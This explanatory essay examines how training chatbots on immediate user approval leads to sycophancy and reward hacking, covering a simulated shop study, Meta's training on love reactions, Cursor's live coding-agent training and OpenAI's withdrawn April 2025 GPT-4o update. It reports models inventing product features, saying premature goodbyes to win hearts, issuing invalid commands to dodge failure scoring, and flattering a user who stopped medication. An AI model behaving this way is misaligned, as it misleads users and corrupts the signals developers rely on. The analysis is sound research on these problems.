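A simulator can still bias training even if its errors don't depend on the conversation. If it consistently overrated one brand, training would teach the chatbot to recommend that brand, because the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. Human ratings have the same problem of systematic bias, but a simulator's bias may be easier to fix, since developers can compare simulated outcomes with real ones.

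A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest benefits possible in a single step. If γ is 0.9 and benefits lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result assumes that the simulated steps are accurate and that later effects matter less and less. It is therefore more reassuring for a television than for a choice of degree, where the main effects may take years to appear.

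The two kinds of training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up content, Llama 3's accuracy on question-and-answer items fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings in the shop, but was 58% after training with simulated outcomes. Training on immediate ratings reduced accuracy on summaries by a similar amount but hardly changed it on dialogues.

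### A study with 200 people

To see whether real people would respond the same way, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and assigned each to one of two Llama 3 chatbots, one trained with ordinary RLHF on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the service. Those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the team used this choice to measure regret.

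| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The average immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05 points, less than the gap of about 0.14 points that chance alone would typically produce with about 100 people in each group. Once participants knew the outcome, the gap was more than one point. The average rating of the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes barely changed, because the participants who had used it had no reason to change their minds.

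For that chatbot, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the team found no significant relationship for the other. How well immediate ratings predict purchase quality thus depends on the chatbot's honesty. If a developer checks ratings against outcomes using an honest early model and finds that they agree, the result could be misleading, because training on those ratings may then remove the honesty that made them informative.

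The study covered only ten scenarios with prewritten chatbot replies, so the results could be less stable than one would expect from 200 participants. The participants were not spending their own money, and the task took about five minutes. "Hindsight" meant reading a line of text shortly after the purchase, which is a much clearer signal than a buyer gets from living with a television for a year.

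### How much the shop resembles real advice

A language model supplied all the training ratings, so the study with people tests the finished chatbots but does not show what training on human ratings would have produced. Liang and colleagues checked the substitution by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The language model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a true agreement rate as low as 74% would produce them about one time in 20.

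The simulated customer may also have been easier to please than real people. In *Machine Bullshit*, after the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customer gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating, whereas people in the study gave it an average of 3.74. The ratings cover different conversations, but if real customers are more sceptical than the simulated one, training on their ratings would reward invented features less.

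The experiment shows the effect of rewarding small chatbots only for immediate satisfaction. Developers of current products combine several signals, including some for accuracy, so a utility of −0.71 is not a prediction for a real shopping assistant.

The choices were also much simpler than most decisions people seek advice on. Each customer had one firm requirement, a few options and an outcome that could be checked in the shop's records. The pharmacist asking whether her cover letter is ready has no such record. To simulate her outcome, a world model would have to predict how a particular hospital would respond to the letter, and it might make the same mistake as the chatbot about what recruiters want. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture decisions made in several stages, and that people with different tastes or attitudes to risk may value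 the same result differently.

### Looking further ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea within a conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for the few turns after a reply, and the reply is scored on the resulting conversation. The reward combines task success with a language model's judgment of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for text the user has to read and write. For example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code based on several wrong guesses about what the user wants, and another asks about those choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. When the score included the next two turns, the questions scored much higher because they led to a correct program.

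In a study with 201 people who used an assistant to write documents, this training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Satisfaction probably matched benefit here, since the writers could see the finished document before giving their final ratings. The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions, answering directly on 72% of a set of unambiguous questions, compared with 90% for the model it started from. The simulation ends with the conversation, so it misses cases where a document pleases its author but later fails with its readers.

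*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being showed no lasting gain two to three weeks afterwards. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than to one that avoided it. This benefit shrank with repeated sessions and did not improve their psychological or social health. Neither result came from training on ratings, but both show that a user's mood during a conversation can be a poor guide to its later effects.

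Real outcomes of this kind are hard to use in training. *Position* (2026) points out that long-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals. Outcomes also depend on much besides the advice. Suppose a better cover letter raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 20% to 25%. A developer would need about 1,100 applicants with each kind of letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would still not know which sentence helped. OpenAI has said it wants to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is hard to use in training for the same reasons.

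*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes going back to users for feedback after they have had time to reflect and act, on the grounds that immediate feedback gives too much weight to surface qualities such as fluency. An easier approach is to ask for two judgments straight away. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked advice once by what the person seeking it would most want now and once by what would help them make progress. This at least keeps comfort from being counted as progress. But the second ranking is still a forecast, as the paper acknowledges, and an answer that sounds wise can influence raters just as the chatbot's claims influenced the shoppers.

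Even a judgment made much later may not be independent of the AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes evaluating a whole series of interactions by whether the person endorses it at a later time T, judging by the preferences they hold then. The verdict can depend on T, since someone may resent hard advice after a week and be grateful for it after a year. The interactions may also have changed those preferences. A shopper can discover that her television isn't 8K whatever the chatbot told her, but someone who has followed a chatbot's career advice for a year may have adopted the idea of success behind that advice.

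## Meta AI: training on love reactions

In the simulated shop, a language model supplied the ratings that trained the chatbots. Meta has instead used the reactions of real people to train its assistant, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on an answer they like and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions, trained new versions of the assistant to get them, and compared the versions in live tests.

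Han and colleagues argue that in ordinary RLHF, annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a reward model fitted to their choices reflects the researchers' idea of a good answer. Users may have different priorities, and Han and colleagues think developers should learn from them directly. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, add in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotators judge isolated questions, while users react in the middle of a task. Users' requests are also more varied. On a measure of how much requests differ from one another, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations scored 0.87, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's crowdworker data.

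Users know things that annotators can't, such as whether a recipe suited their family, but they are also the people an answer can flatter. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers who measured overoptimisation, as saying that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". This matches Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts.

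### From hearts to a reward

Users give hearts to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. A classifier trained on a representative sample could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages.

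Each example contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The team gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a new final layer and trained it with logistic regression, as for thumbs, to estimate the probability of a heart. They call this reward model P[Love]. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of answer, so P[Love]'s probabilities are much too high, but its ranking of answers should stay the same.

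Meta treated answers without a heart as negative examples, so P[Love] learns to predict which answers get hearts. Those may differ from the answers that satisfy the many users who never press the heart.

Training also used two other reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, while the other penalised unsafe answers. The policy started as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The team trained it towards the best of four answers to each prompt, with a KL penalty. They adapted this procedure from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it as a way to balance conflicting objectives and detect reward hacking.

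Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on love was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one, or 0%, 9% and 23% of the total. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The safety prompts were deliberately harmful requests, the helpfulness prompts were mostly instructions and reasoning problems, and the love prompts were ordinary users' messages. An answer that scored well on love therefore did not also have to score well on helpfulness.

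### Hearts and returning users

Meta could have used other signals, such as the tone of a user's next message or whether the user came back the next day. Han and colleagues chose love reactions because they are clearly positive, Meta has enough users to collect many of them, and they correlate with user retention. To measure this correlation, the team compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for several other differences, including how many prompts each user sent on the first day.

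Users whose share of hearted answers was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in the share given a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. If 30% of new users who give no hearts return, the result implies that 31.6% of otherwise similar users who heart one answer in ten return.

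People who already enjoy chatbots are probably more likely both to give love reactions and to come back, and adjusting for how many prompts they send doesn't fully account for that enthusiasm. The reactions themselves may not cause anyone to return, so an assistant trained to earn more of them could get them from the same people without bringing anyone else back.

Even if a change brings people back, it may not benefit them. The case for measuring retention is that people tend to abandon a tool that fails them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this case, saying that the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It distinguishes this from time spent, since a user who finishes quickly may have got exactly what she needed. The argument is convincing for someone who uses ChatGPT to summarise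 documents, but less so for someone who returns for company or reassurance.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* tested that second kind of use. In its larger trial, about 2,000 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Those whose AI sought a relationship with them found it no more helpful than those whose AI avoided one (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100), but they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, said they were more likely to use it again, and were less willing to repair the conflict than people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one.

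It is unclear how much AI companies rely on retention. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that the people he had spoken to who train models' behaviour weren't concerned with it. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. Both accounts could be true, because a company can leave retention out of the training reward and still use return rates to choose which finished version to release. Meta could similarly choose among Llama 4's private variants by their scores.

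### Predicting and winning hearts

Han and colleagues first tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations later than those in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it scored a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen answer without one. The two answers usually came from different conversations, so P[Love] may have done well partly by detecting which conversations attract hearts. Users give hearts most often when they talk to the assistant as a companion, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing.

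A reward model used to train a policy has to rank answers to the same prompt. The team used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to check whether a reward model could learn to do this from individually labelled answers. They kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good if the annotator had chosen it and bad otherwise. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the original comparisons. But the random draw made good and bad answers about equally common for every kind of prompt, so recognising the topic didn't help the reward model predict the labels, whereas it does help predict love reactions.

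Across ten versions of the assistant, P[Love]'s average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but the true correlation is probably at least 0.8. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They had not trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation alone doesn't show that P[Love] stays accurate once a policy is trained to raise its score.

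In live tests of the three new versions, P[Love]'s average score was 18% higher for the moderate version than for the baseline and 33% higher for the aggressive one. Hearts increased by 9.7% and 28%, somewhat less than the scores, but the differences are within the margin of error. The table gives hearts and goodbyes per million messages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
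| Hearts per million | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Messages with "bye" per million | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The aggressive version earned 280 more hearts per million messages, with a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374. The moderate version earned 97 more, with an interval of 7 to 187. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the team treated every message as independent even though some users send many messages and give many hearts. The aggressive version's gain is large enough that this hardly matters, but the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

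The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Other users may not want this tone. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their past conversations. It classified 84.5% as preferring a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% as preferring a casual, friendly one. Meta AI's users may differ, but a reward based on 0.1% of messages could still give a small, expressive group a large influence over how the assistant talks to everyone.

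### The cost in helpfulness, safety and accuracy

Han and colleagues describe the lower helpfulness scores as losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the scores have no natural zero, so the gaps between scores are more informative. A gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies that they would prefer it to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The aggressive version's loss is similar in size to the effects of agreement and length described in earlier sections.

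But the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments, which Meta was trying to improve on. If users value something that annotators miss, the score could fall even as the assistant becomes more useful. Part of the baseline's lead may also come from exploiting the helpfulness model's errors, since the baseline's training gave no weight to love reactions. Han and colleagues did not report human judgments of helpfulness, or whether users of the new versions came back more often.

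Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and did not rise further in the aggressive one. P[Love] tended to score even correct refusals low, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. The team tried to filter such examples out of its training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Wrongful refusals fell slightly in both new versions.

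P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, although users did give hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Its scores correlated only weakly with answer length (0.10), and training changed the average length of answers by no more than 2%.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

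P[Love] gave a high score to a reply that told a user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, then said it again after each further message. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition from the moderate version, although its messages contained "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline's.

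Replies from both new versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. Some of the missing questions were probably filler, such as how else the assistant could help, but others were useful. In one example, when a user said their day was going badly, the baseline's reply ended with a question about what was on the user's mind. The reply with the higher P[Love] score listed support resources instead.

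Users tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In most of those cases, the user's decision to leave probably prompted both the assistant's goodbye and the heart. The assistant learned to say goodbye without waiting for the user to finish. P[Love] took the earlier conversation as input, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye is unwelcome after a greeting. But earlier versions of the assistant presumably made that mistake too rarely for the data to show how users react to it.

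Goodbyes account for only a small part of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version wrote 20,800 more messages containing "bye" per million than the baseline did. If each was twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone. A developer can detect premature goodbyes by counting a word, but would find it much harder to tell whether extra warmth is helping users or only pleasing them.

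### Rewarding love only when the answer helps

Han and colleagues limited these problems by trying several weights and comparing the results. They suggest a better solution, which is to reward love only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Suppose a plain, useful answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 1 for love, a warm, useful one scores 1.4 and 2, and a premature goodbye scores 0.5 and 5. If answers are ranked by love alone, the goodbye ranks first. It also ranks first if a developer adds the two scores with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for love. The goodbye then gets 1.85 and the warm answer 1.58, because a high enough love score can make up for any lack of help. If love counts only for answers that score at least 1 for helpfulness, the warm, useful answer ranks first.

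The team did not test this. A fixed threshold would be hard to set, because helpfulness scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. A developer could instead require each answer to score nearly as well as the baseline's answer to the same prompt. Either way, annotators would regain much of the influence they lose under Meta's argument, because an answer could earn credit for love only if they would probably approve of it. The threshold would protect users only from faults that the helpfulness model can detect. A warm answer with a subtle factual error could still pass, and so could one that praised a bad business plan.

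### Later training on live signals

A later Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about user signals. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. Predictions of thumbs-up and further messages agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but the team concluded that user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

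One reason was "ending bias". Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the clarifying questions before it, so the reward model favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which let the reward model score well by recognising the use. The reward model also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

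Nie and colleagues therefore kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used predicted user signals only to help select training examples. Relying on annotators did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In live tests, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

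Removing a bias from the reward model may not be enough either. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Their training did increase engagement overall, with live gains in seven of the eight versions released after launch. But engagement was also their goal, so these gains, like Meta AI's retention figures, are limited evidence of benefit.

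In programming, user feedback is more closely tied to the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent on live users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted. That model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss.

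Cursor's agent also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The team had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward to stop this. Meta's assistant had learned to ask fewer questions, so whether training encourages questions depends on how the reward is designed.

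They argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users are trying to get things done and will react when the model fails. This holds only for faults that users notice, such as an agent no longer editing their code.

Users' written replies contain more information than a heart or thumbs-up reaction. In the ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues studied, only 1.25% of user messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while in 26.5% the user tried a request again and gave some feedback on the previous answer. The team had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In an experiment with simulated users who pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong, this training raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always knew which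 step was wrong, which real users often don't.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' feedback improved answers to short benchmark questions, but not to longer, more complex ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from what users do. A customer who politely gives up on a shopping assistant doesn't buy anything, and a returned item or cancelled booking can reveal a problem the customer couldn't see at the time. But behaviour is also biased, since a customer who never discovers that her television lacks 8K has no reason to return it.

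## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began rolling the update out to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved both the model's intelligence and its personality.

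Users soon began posting examples of extravagant praise. CNN (2025) described a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment". Another user reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and gone on a spiritual journey. The reply began, "I am so proud of you." According to Gerken's BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case.

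These examples don't show how often the model behaved this way, because people tend to post the most striking replies, and the toaster story was plainly a joke. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern in its post of May 2, writing that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

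The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had complained in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of" updates made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

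### OpenAI's account of the cause

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, more specific explanation was that the April update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to training separately before combining them into one model, and each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model towards sycophancy once they were combined.

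The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

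Changes that each pass on their own can still fail when combined. Suppose the old reward scores a flattering answer 0.6 points below a plain one, and each of three changes narrows that gap by 0.25 points. The last column applies the optimal policy formula from the section on agreement, with β = 5 in Shapira and colleagues' notation and a starting model that flatters half the time.

| Changes included | Score of the flattering answer relative to the plain one | Flattery after training |
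|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 5% |
| Any one | −0.35 | 15% |
| Any two | −0.10 | 38% |
| All three | +0.15 | 68% |

Any one change alone raises flattery from 5% to 15%, but training still makes it much rarer than it was in the starting model. An engineer would notice that rise only by measuring flattery. Together, the three changes raise it by far more than the sum of the separate rises.

The thumbs signal is therefore a likely cause of the April behaviour, but nobody has isolated its effect. OpenAI's post gives no results for a version trained without it. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. The system prompt may also have contributed. VentureBeat (2025) quoted Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the company had launched the update with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". The prompt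 can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI still restored the old model after correcting the prompt. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also noted that the release contained new model weights as well as a new prompt.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its account is more definite than OpenAI's public one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

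User approval had also shaped GPT-4o before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a method OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. This may help explain why GG was sycophantic even before OpenAI added the thumbs signal.

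### Why the release tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that flattered ordinary users. OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec and was studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

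OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving new versions to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. One candidate, called HH, became the April update. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test had the same bias as the training because both relied on users' approval. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings teaches the model to flatter, and users' preference for flattery then makes that model look better in the test. A larger test would measure users' approval more precisely but would not remove the bias.

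Suppose half of a company's candidate updates help users and the other half only flatter them, and an A/B test passes 80% of each kind. Half of the updates that pass are still flattering. If a separate sycophancy test passes 80% of the helpful updates but only 20% of the flattering ones, 80% of the updates that pass it are helpful.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose among versions of the update. Engineers had made many and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and HH stood out when users tried those. As with Meta's private variants of Llama 4, choosing the version that users rate highest can mean choosing the one they most overrate.

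The main check that did not depend on users' approval was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour. Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

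OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval was not evidence that the testers were wrong, because the testers were judging something that the A/B test couldn't measure. The decision was easier to defend at the time, since a few employees' impressions can be mistaken, and a company that always put them above users' preferences would impose its own taste on everyone.

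HH won an A/B test but drew public complaints within days, possibly because each rating applied to a single answer. A compliment can be pleasant once but tiresome when every idea receives one. María Victoria Carro, a researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust if it is too obvious. The people who complained online were also not a random sample, and the average user may still have preferred HH.

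Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Futurism, said the company seemed unaware of the extent of the problem until users complained on sites such as Reddit. OpenAI says it was monitoring early use and internal signals as well as feedback. Either way, a model that flattered people more subtly would have drawn fewer complaints and might have stayed in use much longer.

### Promises and later sycophancy tests

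After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on imperfect measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and let some users volunteer to try models earlier. In its April 29 post, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

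The sycophancy tests appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. OpenAI scored answers to conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as whether people liked a model.

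These reductions are large, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar graders produced the training scores and the test results, GPT-5 may have improved partly by learning forms of flattery that the graders miss. The A/B figures come from a random sample of real answers, which guards against a model that behaves well only on the test prompts, but not against flattery that the grader fails to detect. An independent check would need people or differently trained models to look for sycophancy in the same answers.

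In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance. It also reported that working with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

OpenAI has been less specific about its use of ratings. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not give the new weights or methods. OpenAI still learns from users. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer. According to the system card, OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include users' preferences, their decisions to switch models and measured correctness. Measured correctness can correct the other signals when an answer pleases users but is wrong.

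### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluators, described a swift backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff. Some told the Times they felt they had lost a friend. In an interview titled *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Nick Turley said that failing to keep GPT-4o available "was a miss" and that OpenAI would restore it for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The strength of users' attachment had surprised him.

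GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than sycophancy. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reported complaints that GPT-5 was slower, gave shorter answers and allowed fewer prompts. A user could miss GPT-4o's warmth or detailed answers without wanting it to endorse bad ideas. Altman promised a warmer model and more control over its personality, and by the autumn users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

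Letting users choose a style accommodates their different tastes, and there may be no default that suits hundreds of millions of people. But the style a user chooses may not be good for them. Someone who wants reassurance may choose the friendliest style for the same reason they would give a flattering answer a thumbs-up.

It is also hard to tell from users' attachment to ChatGPT whether it benefits them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

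The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't prove that flattery caused the crises, and they weren't limited to the few days of the April update. But a company can't judge the risk of such harm from average satisfaction alone, because harm to a small group barely changes the average.

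Commercial pressure continued after the safer model came out. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could reach that goal by improving ChatGPT's answers or by returning to the behaviour that had made HH successful in its A/B test.

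### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

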